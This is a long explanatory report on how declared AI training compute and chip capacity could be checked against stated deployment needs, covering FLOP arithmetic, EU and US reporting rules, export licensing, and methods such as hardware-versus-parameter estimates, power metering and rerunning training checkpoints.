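# Checking whether declared AI training compute matches stated deployment needs

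## What is declared, and what would it be checked against?

A compute declaration is a formal statement by an AI developer, data-centre owner or state of how many AI chips it has, what it trains on them and which services it plans to run on them. Compute is the processing work that these chips do, or their capacity to do it. Governments and researchers are interested in these declarations because the most capable AI systems need a lot of compute, and large collections of chips are hard to hide. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, its location and how it is divided between kinds of work among the things outsiders could verify today or in the near future. The Board adds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

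### Chips, operations and utilisation

An AI chip is a processor that does very many multiplications and additions at once. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of numbers that can have a fractional part. Engineers measure the size of a computing job in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has a theoretical peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the numerical precision usually used in training. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates the largest developers' capacity in this unit in *AI Chip Users*.

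Chips rarely work at their peak for long, because they wait for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload obtains. The total for a job is then a product:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20% utilisation they perform half as many FLOP but use the same number of chip-hours, so an honest operator's compute use can look different depending on whether it is recorded in chip-hours or FLOP.

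Training is computation that creates or changes a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Some rules also count the computation used to generate training data. Inference is running a trained model, either for customers (external inference) or for the developer's own staff and research (internal inference). Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Training adds a second pass that calculates how each parameter should change, so it takes about three times as much arithmetic per fragment of text as inference. Large training runs also need fast links between chips.

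Checking is difficult mainly because training AI models and running them are similar tasks. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. Some companies now sell chips specialised for inference. MIRI expects these to be inefficient at the main phase of training, if they work for it at all, but thinks a determined state might use them anyway. Only a chip designed from the start to prevent training would rule this out.

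Contracts can restrict chips to one purpose even when the hardware could serve others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developer may lack the operational control to move that capacity to research. Developers face fewer barriers to moving compute within their own holdings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a share-sale filing quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. The pool is therefore fungible only within limits, which depend partly on the company's contracts.

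### Four kinds of declaration

In an inventory, an owner lists its chips by type, number and location. The owner is often not the user. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and such companies rent a lot of capacity to others. An inspector therefore has to match the owner's list of chips with the user's account of what it ran on them.

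A training-run declaration states the model, dates and FLOP for a single job. An allocation declaration states how the operator divides all its chip time among kinds of work over a given period. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish such a division regularly and that outside auditors verify it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example with invented figures, in which 19% of a company's compute goes to serving customers, 64% goes to research on more capable models and 7% is listed as idle.

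In a declaration of need, the operator justifies its capacity by describing a service, the volume of use it expects and the quality it intends to offer. Inspectors can check the other declarations against chips, logs and meters. They can repeat the calculations in a declaration of need, but they cannot measure the parts that are forecasts or intentions.

### Correct, complete, proportionate

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of how to test such statements. It adapts a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and covers only large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for months. A "Prover" declares which clusters it owns and how it uses them, and a "Verifier" checks that the declarations are correct and complete.

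Correctness means that the Prover did the training or inference it declared, on the chips it declared. Baker and colleagues treat compliance with the rules as a separate check, since a developer can truthfully report a run that an agreement forbids. Even counting chips takes care, because inspectors may be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly included deceiving on-site inspectors.

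To check completeness, the Verifier must establish both that known clusters did no undeclared work and that no unknown clusters exist. These tasks require largely different methods, and designers often address only one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes how to monitor the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, but leaves undeclared chips out of scope. A party with something to hide will exploit the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues rate a whole regime by its least reliable part. The search must also extend beyond the leading developers, which together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

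A declaration can be correct and complete even if the declarer holds several times the capacity that the stated purpose requires. A proportionality check compares declared capacity with what the stated need would justify, including a margin for peaks, failures and growth. Diplomats have long had similar arguments about uranium enrichment plants. The framework of Baker and colleagues has no corresponding step, because the rules they consider concern models, data and code, and an idle chip breaks none of them.

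An invented data centre makes the difference visible. Its operator runs a translation service and files this return for a period of 90 days:

| Declaration | What the operator states |
|---|---|
| Inventory | 10,000 H100-equivalents at one site |
| Training runs | One, of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to update the translation model |
| Allocation | 15% of chip-hours on serving users, 5% on training, 80% idle |
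| Need | A translation service that occupies 2,000 chips at its daily peak |

Inspectors count 10,000 chips, search for others and find none. Training used 5% of the period's 21.6 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation comes to the declared 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Power readings confirm that the chips reported as idle were idle, and the return is correct and complete.

The operator's 10,000 chips are still out of proportion to its stated deployment needs. With a generous margin of one half, a peak of 2,000 chips justifies 3,000, and the operator has given no reason for the other 7,000. If a rule on large training runs began at 10²⁵ FLOP, those 7,000 chips could reach it in about 41 days at the same utilisation. The inspectors therefore know how quickly the operator could break such a rule, though it has broken none and may never intend to.

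The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the proportionality test. An operator that passes the test can still carry out a large training run, though more slowly than it could with surplus chips. Suppose the operator sold its surplus and kept only the 3,000 chips its need justifies. If it then closed the translation service and used all 3,000 for training, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 96 days.

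### Who would want the test

A regulator whose rules apply above a set number of training FLOP has the simplest use for a declared compute figure. The law in some places already requires training runs to be reported. For a finished run, the figure needs to be correct, while the question of whether the compute is proportionate to the stated deployment need applies to runs that have not begun. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would give notice before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would verify the notice before granting access. If a customer ordered 10,000 chips for a service that needs 3,000, the provider would have grounds to ask whether a notice is missing.

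States that agree to limit large training runs face a harder version of this problem. MIRI imagines a party that insists "I'm only using these chips for inference" and says the others need some way to verify this. If they could watch every chip all the time, they could detect forbidden training as it started without knowing how many chips each party needs. But a party that expelled the inspectors would keep its chips, and the time the others had to respond would depend on how many more chips it had than it needed.

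A chip exporter has to assess a customer's declared use before shipping. Under US guidance, suspicious signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and exporters may not avoid it by choosing not to look. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a check in which the seller compares the declared use with corporate records of the customer's line of business. They rate its effectiveness as low. The check can catch a customer with no plausible use for AI chips, but it is much less useful against a real software company that orders five times as many chips as it needs. To catch that, the exporter would need an estimate of how many chips the declared service requires.

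### Need for what?

The translation company could justify its 7,000 surplus chips by saying that it expects five times as many users within 18 months, which would raise its peak use from 2,000 chips to 10,000. It could also say that it is developing a better model. Either answer may be honest, but the first expands "need" to include expected demand, and the second expands it to include model development.

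Anthropic's accounts show how widely the meanings of "deployment needs" can differ. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that $2.38 billion of this, at most 27%, went to serving paying customers. Free access took up to $640 million by the outlet's estimate, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Spending is an imperfect measure of chip time, since capacity bought at short notice costs more per unit. Even so, an inspector who counted only current paying customers could justify only about a quarter of the spending.

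That would probably be too strict, even on its own terms. Anthropic also states that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available to it, so even without a forecast, "present need" could mean either the compute customers use today or the larger amount they would use if they could get it. The larger amount depends on price, which the company sets.

Developers have to forecast their needs because they order capacity long before they use it. Anthropic links its recent revenue to purchases it made 12 to 18 months earlier, and Tom's Hardware puts the total for the deals named in Anthropic's S-1 filing at roughly $800 billion, with terms running as late as 2036. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments bind the company, while its customers can leave at any time. If they leave, a developer that declared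 its need in good faith will have far more capacity than it can justify. An inspector who finds a surplus cannot tell from its size alone whether the forecast was dishonest or merely wrong.

"Deployment needs" are hardest to bound when they include developing the next model. Gan describes customers, research on stronger models and research on safety as competing for the same chips. The number of users sets some limit on how much compute a service can use, but research can always use the remaining chips for more experiments or a larger model. Outsiders also have little to check a claimed research need against. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of how AI might speed up its own development, reports almost no data on what laboratories spend on inference for their own research.

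Which meanings of "need" count depends on the purpose of the check. If a regulator only requires notice of large training runs, training the next model is a lawful reason to own chips, and the developer only has to declare it. Where states have agreed to limit such runs, training the next model is the restricted activity and cannot justify capacity. An exporter will usually have to accept some forecast, because its customer has not yet installed the chips. A usable declaration of need would therefore give separate quantities for present service, forecast service and development, each with its own date. If it gave only a single figure for "AI services", an inspector could not tell which of these needs the capacity exceeded.

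## What must be declared today?

The law today requires companies to declare little of the information needed for this check. Legislators in Europe and the United States have based their rules on the FLOP used to train a single model, mostly to decide which developers have further duties. Applicants for US chip export licenses must state a purpose, but they don't have to calculate how many chips that purpose requires.

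### The European Union's thresholds

The EU's AI Act applies to providers, meaning companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and place it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains two thresholds. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the training. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model matches or exceeds the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm on the scale of the whole EU market. Its provider must then also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

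The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes pre-training, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a broad range of data, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ for the rest could therefore publish an accurate pre-training figure below the threshold and still have to notify the Commission.

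What counts toward the total is still unsettled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. It warns that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it only has to document what it changed.

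A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a given model three years later with a sixteenth of the compute. Erben and colleagues propose using the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and updating it regularly. The European Commission describes the threshold as under review in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

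### Two weeks to notify

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-capability condition, or of it becoming known that the model will. The notification must include information showing this, which for a model above the threshold would normally mean its training compute. The same article of the law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, lets the provider argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

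The timing of the notification depends on when a provider "knows" that a run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can usually foresee this because they plan their compute budgets before training starts. Erben and colleagues propose that notification be due when the developer commits resources to pre-training, and they ask for a clearer definition of reasonable certainty. Without one, a developer might claim that it only knew when the run passed the threshold. A run on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation takes about 29 days to reach that point, so the notification could arrive 43 days after training began.

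If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can still designate the model after learning of it. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk but does not have to publish their training compute, so outsiders can see which models are listed without being able to check the compute figures behind the listings.

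### Records the Commission can request

Providers keep most of their compute figures in their own files. *Annex XI* (2024) requires them to document the computational resources used for training, for example in FLOP, along with the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. They give these records on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models. Some providers of open-source models are exempt, unless their model poses systemic risk.

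The energy figure can help check the declared compute only if it comes from separate measurements, such as electricity meter readings. A provider that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the compute it used. Comparing that estimate with the declared compute would not test the declaration, because both figures come from the same number.

The FLOP total and training time give a rough idea of how many chips were used. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 60 days implies about 9,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. But the provider may own ten times as many, and the documentation doesn't cover the others because it only describes the model. It also omits the compute used to serve customers, which can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude for widely used systems.

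The translation company from the earlier example would have very little to declare under these rules. Its training run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls between the two thresholds. The model might count as general-purpose because it generates text, or it might not because translation is too narrow a task. The company would have to document the run if the model counts as general-purpose, but the higher threshold would not require it to notify the Commission either way. Nothing in these provisions would reveal that the company held 10,000 chips and left 80% of their time unused.

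### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

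Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request a provider's documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose and deadline of its request, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not limit how many chips a company may hold, so the Commission would probably need some other basis for asking a company to justify surplus capacity, such as evidence of a training run that the company had failed to report.

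The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright. The Commission said more than thirty companies were involved but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

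These accounts do not list training compute among the subjects of the requests. It may still have come up indirectly, since Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, infers that the Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk and drafted their documentation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, including how many had occurred, what effects they had in the EU and how the companies responded.

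The same newsletter describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. Erben and colleagues also treat how to verify declared runs and check for undeclared ones as an open question.

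### The United States: a lapsed inventory

The United States briefly had a rule that covered capacity as well as training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing training of models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report who held the models' parameters, how they protected them and how the models performed in safety tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order the first example of a compute threshold in force.

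The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters with machines connected by fast links and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough to carry out 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Because the duty followed from possession, it would have covered idle chips. The owner did not have to explain why it needed a cluster of that size.

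The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to turn these duties into quarterly reporting requirements. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

States have since passed their own laws, which use compute mainly to determine who must comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. When they release such a model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses, but they need not disclose the compute total or the expected volume of use. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶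 operations.

Recent federal measures have been voluntary. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others. The terms described in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* concern how AI systems behave and do not include reporting on compute. In October, three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's digest *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

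### Statements of purpose in the chip trade

A company that needs a US licence to export AI chips applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The application names the buyer and the end user, gives the quantity and value of the chips, and describes their specific end use. Unlike the AI Act's documentation, it therefore states both a number of chips and their purpose. BIS can check the end user before it grants the licence and inspect the chips after delivery.

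Where US rules have limited quantity, however, they have not based the limit on the buyer's need. A January 2025 rule set country-wide caps but let many customers buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year outside those caps. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, the bureau allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips around the level of Nvidia's H200, on the condition that the volume of a product going to China not exceed half the volume sold to US customers. A Chinese company could order five times what its service requires and stay within that limit, provided US customers bought enough of the same chip.

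Under BIS guidance, exporters should be suspicious of a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the chips. This comes closer to checking whether an order is proportionate to the buyer's needs. It can expose a buyer who plans to send the chips elsewhere, but not one who has a suitable building and an inflated forecast of how much compute it will need.

These rules differ in which parts of a declaration they cover:

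| Rule | Training compute | Total capacity | Stated purpose | Comparison of capacity with need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In notifications and documentation | No | No statement for the chips | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Planned and ongoing runs above the threshold | Large clusters | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Threshold only | No | Intended uses of the model | No |
| US export licensing | No | Quantity in the order | End use of the chips | No set calculation |

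None of the four rules covers whether a developer's capacity fits a stated need, and two of them don't require the developer to declare how much compute it used. California regulators only need to know that a developer has passed the threshold, and export officials deal with chips that have not yet been used.

Chinese officials have asked some buyers why they need Nvidia's chips. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the authorities had summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance to explain their purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips. In December, the Financial Times reported that regulators were considering an approval process for the H200 in which buyers would explain why domestic chips could not meet their needs. The officials were concerned about dependence on a foreign supplier, so a company could answer them by showing that its software runs badly on Chinese chips, without justifying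 how many Nvidia chips it wanted.

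## How can a declared training run be checked?

A developer can calculate the FLOP in a training run either from the chips it used or from the model it trained. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures so that a regulator can compare them.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware estimate is chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds × utilisation, as in the translation company example. The most advanced models usually take two to four months to train, and machines fail and return during a run that long, so an operator should add up the chip-hours from its records. Erben and colleagues estimate about one failure every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and suggest that regulators accept totals and averages instead of a log for every chip.

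Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, according to NVIDIA's *llama31 405b dgxc benchmarking e*, a guide to measuring how fast chips train one model. Confusing the two formats therefore doubles or halves the result. When an operator mixes formats and cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues would use the peak for the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

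Utilisation is harder to check because it depends on the developer's software. Language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of the chips' peak performance. The usual measure counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, but chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator declares 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. A declaration should specify whether its total includes repeated calculations.

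### Counting from the model

The second estimate needs no information about chips:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. The formula applies to dense transformers. Most language models are transformers, and a dense one uses every parameter for every token. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training also requires a second pass, which takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

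The formula leaves out most of the arithmetic in attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer, so Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula for training on very long documents.

A developer can make this estimate before training begins, but an outsider may find it harder to get the inputs, because developers tend to guard a model's design and the size of its dataset more closely than the number of chips they used.

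### Both estimates for one model

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is old for an AI model, but it is still a useful example because Meta published its parameter count, number of training tokens and chip-hours. Erben and colleagues note that developers seldom report training compute.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's figures, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. The check also requires utilisation, which was 38% to 43% according to the blogger aarnphm's notes on Meta's paper. Meta used 16-bit numbers, so the relevant peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100.

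| Estimate | Calculation | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, simple formula | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameters, with attention and text length | Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, at 38% utilisation | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.38 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, at 43% utilisation | The same with 0.43 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |

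The hardware estimate is 10% to 25% higher than the simple parameter estimate. Attention explains part of the gap. NVIDIA's guide gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each sequence of 8,192 tokens. That comes to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole run, which supports the detailed count.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the chip-hours. The published utilisation applies only while the chips are training, but the hours may also cover restarts, tests or later stages of training. Hardware failures alone would explain little, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilisation in this run by about 1%. Average utilisation over all the hours would have to be 37%, just below the published range, to match the detailed count. The two estimates therefore agree about as well as their inputs allow, and both are well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

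### Sparse models, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Many newer models are sparse. In the most common kind, the mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, so the formula should include only the parameters active for that token. Kimi K2 has roughly 1 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion for each token, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. If a developer trained such a model on 15 trillion tokens, the correct count would be 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting every parameter would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the model far above the EU threshold.

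The hardware estimate needs no such correction, because chips spend no time on inactive sub-networks. It does need correcting for a finer kind of sparsity, in which developers set half the parameters in each small block to zero, because chips have a separate peak speed for that pattern.

Reinforcement learning complicates the parameter estimate further. In this stage, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the parameters. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Suppose the model generates ten answers of equal length and the developer trains on one. For each token in that answer, generating all ten answers takes 20 FLOP per active parameter and training takes 6, which together are more than four times what the simple formula gives. If a second model does the scoring, that takes additional compute.

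The hardware estimate includes all this work, provided the developer counts the chips that generated the answers. But it cannot separate techniques that share chips, so Erben and colleagues advise regulators not to exempt particular techniques from the total. Each stage also needs its own utilisation figure, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak performance when generating text than when training on it.

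There is disagreement over whether training compute should include the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. Erben and colleagues would leave it out for general-purpose synthetic data, since a developer can store the data and use it to train many models. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act suggests including it. Counting this compute is difficult in practice because developers discard much of what they generate. If a developer keeps one answer in a hundred, and the model that writes them is as large as the one in training, each token kept took 200 FLOP per parameter to produce, about 33 times the compute needed to train on it. An inspector who sees only the finished dataset cannot tell how much the developer discarded. If the developer bought the text through another company's service, the developer may not know how much compute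 was used either.

### What agreement between estimates can show

Erben and colleagues report that honest estimates of training compute from hardware and from parameters can differ by up to a factor of 2. They treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. For gaps between 2 and 10, a regulator would have to ask for the inputs to the estimates. For example, a developer might report 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its chips and 8 × 10²⁴ from its parameters. These figures differ by a factor of about 6, and the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP lies between them.

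The hardware and parameter estimates are also less independent than they look. NVIDIA's guide calculates utilisation by dividing the FLOP the model requires by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak in the same time. If a developer uses that formula over the whole run to get the utilisation for its hardware estimate, the chips and the time cancel out, and the hardware estimate necessarily equals the parameter estimate.

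A regulator can learn more from the comparison by leaving out the developer's utilisation figure. Meta's 30.84 million H100-hours would have produced 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed, or between 2.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ at the typical utilisation of 20% to 60%. The chip-hours alone therefore place the model above the EU threshold, unless Meta's software was unusually slow. Dividing the parameter-based compute estimate by the full-speed figure gives an implied utilisation of 35%, which is plausible, but the developer would need to explain a result of 3% or 90%.

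These checks do not expose a developer that misreports consistently. If it halves both the chip-hours and the training tokens in its report, both estimates fall by half and the implied utilisation stays the same. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures cannot detect fraud, and that direct verification would require access to the hardware. A regulator needs at least one figure that the developer did not supply to catch this kind of misreporting.

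### Records from outside the developer

Erben and colleagues suggest inferring the hours of chip use from the energy consumed during training, then using those hours to make a separate FLOP estimate. An electricity meter could supply the energy readings, but they must be detailed enough to distinguish the run's consumption from that of everything else in the building.

Meta's published emissions figures would not help check its reported chip-hours, because Meta appears to have calculated the emissions from those hours. For each of the three Llama 3.1 models, the figures come to about 290 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per million chip-hours.

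In *llama 3 training*, Willison quotes Meta as saying that tens of thousands of chips sometimes started or stopped work together, which changed the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly. An inspector with the utility's meter records could probably use such jumps to check when a large run began and ended.

Cloud providers also keep records of their customers' chip use, for billing and to monitor performance, so they can report how many chips a customer had, for how long and what network connected them. Tens of thousands of chips with fast links, rented for weeks, suggest a large training run. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation gives a rough upper limit on the compute used for the run. Data on traffic between the chips can narrow the estimate.

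This check works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies. Meta trained Llama on its own clusters, so there was no outside provider to ask. Location is another obstacle for the EU, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to support their declarations.

A regulator can also estimate training compute from the finished model's scores on standard tests. Scaling laws are empirical relationships between a model's training compute and its error in predicting text it has not seen, and that error helps predict the test scores. The regulator can therefore work backwards from scores to error to compute, without any secret information. Erben and colleagues suggest this method for spot checks on models declared well below the threshold.

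A model's score depends heavily on the developer's methods. Better algorithms produce the same score with less compute, and a model can score higher by working longer on each question after training. A high score from a model with a small declared run may therefore reflect an advance in research. It gives a regulator a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence that the declared figure is false.

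Employees are another source of evidence, because an internally consistent false report would probably involve several people who know the real figures. Erben and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers at both developers and cloud providers, and EU whistleblower law already applies to breaches of the AI Act.

### Estimating FLOP from power and data traffic

Inspectors might instead take measurements while the chips are running. One 2026 experiment tested an estimator that used readings of power draw, memory activity and traffic between chips, without access to the training code. The researcher ran small transformers on random tokens, using a workstation with two Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip. The runs covered 88 configurations, which varied in model size, text length and other settings. He calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the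 rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

A simple formula had a median error of 15.1% using all three signals and 12.9% using power alone. A small neural network that also used the job's duration and ratios between the signals had a median error of 10.4%.

The researcher then tried to mislead the estimator. His strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst configuration the estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the most accurate on ordinary jobs but also the easiest to mislead. Even the 41% error is smaller than the difference between honest paper estimates, which can be a factor of 2. If the same errors held at full scale, an estimator like this would be a useful check on a declared total.

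The experiment gives little reason to assume that its results would hold for large declared runs. Those runs use thousands of newer chips, while the tests used two chips and covered only training jobs that kept both busy at least 80% of the time. One person designed both the estimator and the attacks, so an independent team might find stronger attacks. The readings also came from software on the machine being tested, and an operator under inspection would control that software.

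A meter on the power cable avoids that last problem, but power use does not translate directly into FLOP. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small language model on 48 H100s with software that lets outsiders repeat every step exactly. The chips drew about half their maximum power on average but ran at about 5% of their peak speed. An inspector who assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated about eight times the actual FLOP.

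In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much undeclared work an external power meter could fail to rule out if the operator tried to hide it. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. Using measurements from Nvidia A100s, they put the worst case at 1.16 times the chips' full capacity for the period at the declared number format. In that case, power readings alone would set almost no useful limit. In their adversarial test, the hidden work came to at least 41% of capacity.

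With the strongest additional restrictions, including the right to rerun the declared work, the figure falls to 0.059. On a cluster that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in the period, that would still leave room for 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meters therefore seem most useful when an inspector can also check what the chips were computing.

### Rerunning part of the training

An inspector can test a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at a given moment. Repeating the training that followed one checkpoint, with the same data, should produce the next checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses this idea in a scheme for verifying large training runs. It adapts the scheme from proof of learning, a method by which a developer shows that it trained a model itself.

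In Shavit's scheme, the developer keeps a "training transcript" containing its settings, the data in the order of use and a series of checkpoints. It first gives the inspector only hashes of these files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It lets the developer keep the contents secret, but changing the file later would change the hash and reveal the alteration. At random moments, the chips' built-in software also hashes whatever part of the model is in memory and stores the result as a separate record.

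An inspector later examines a random sample of chips and asks for the transcript behind each stored hash. The developer loads the files into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The two sides rerun a few segments there and check that each ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint. If the transcript passes this check, they can calculate the run's FLOP from it. Shavit estimates that, for an owner with 100,000 H100s, an inspector would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end.

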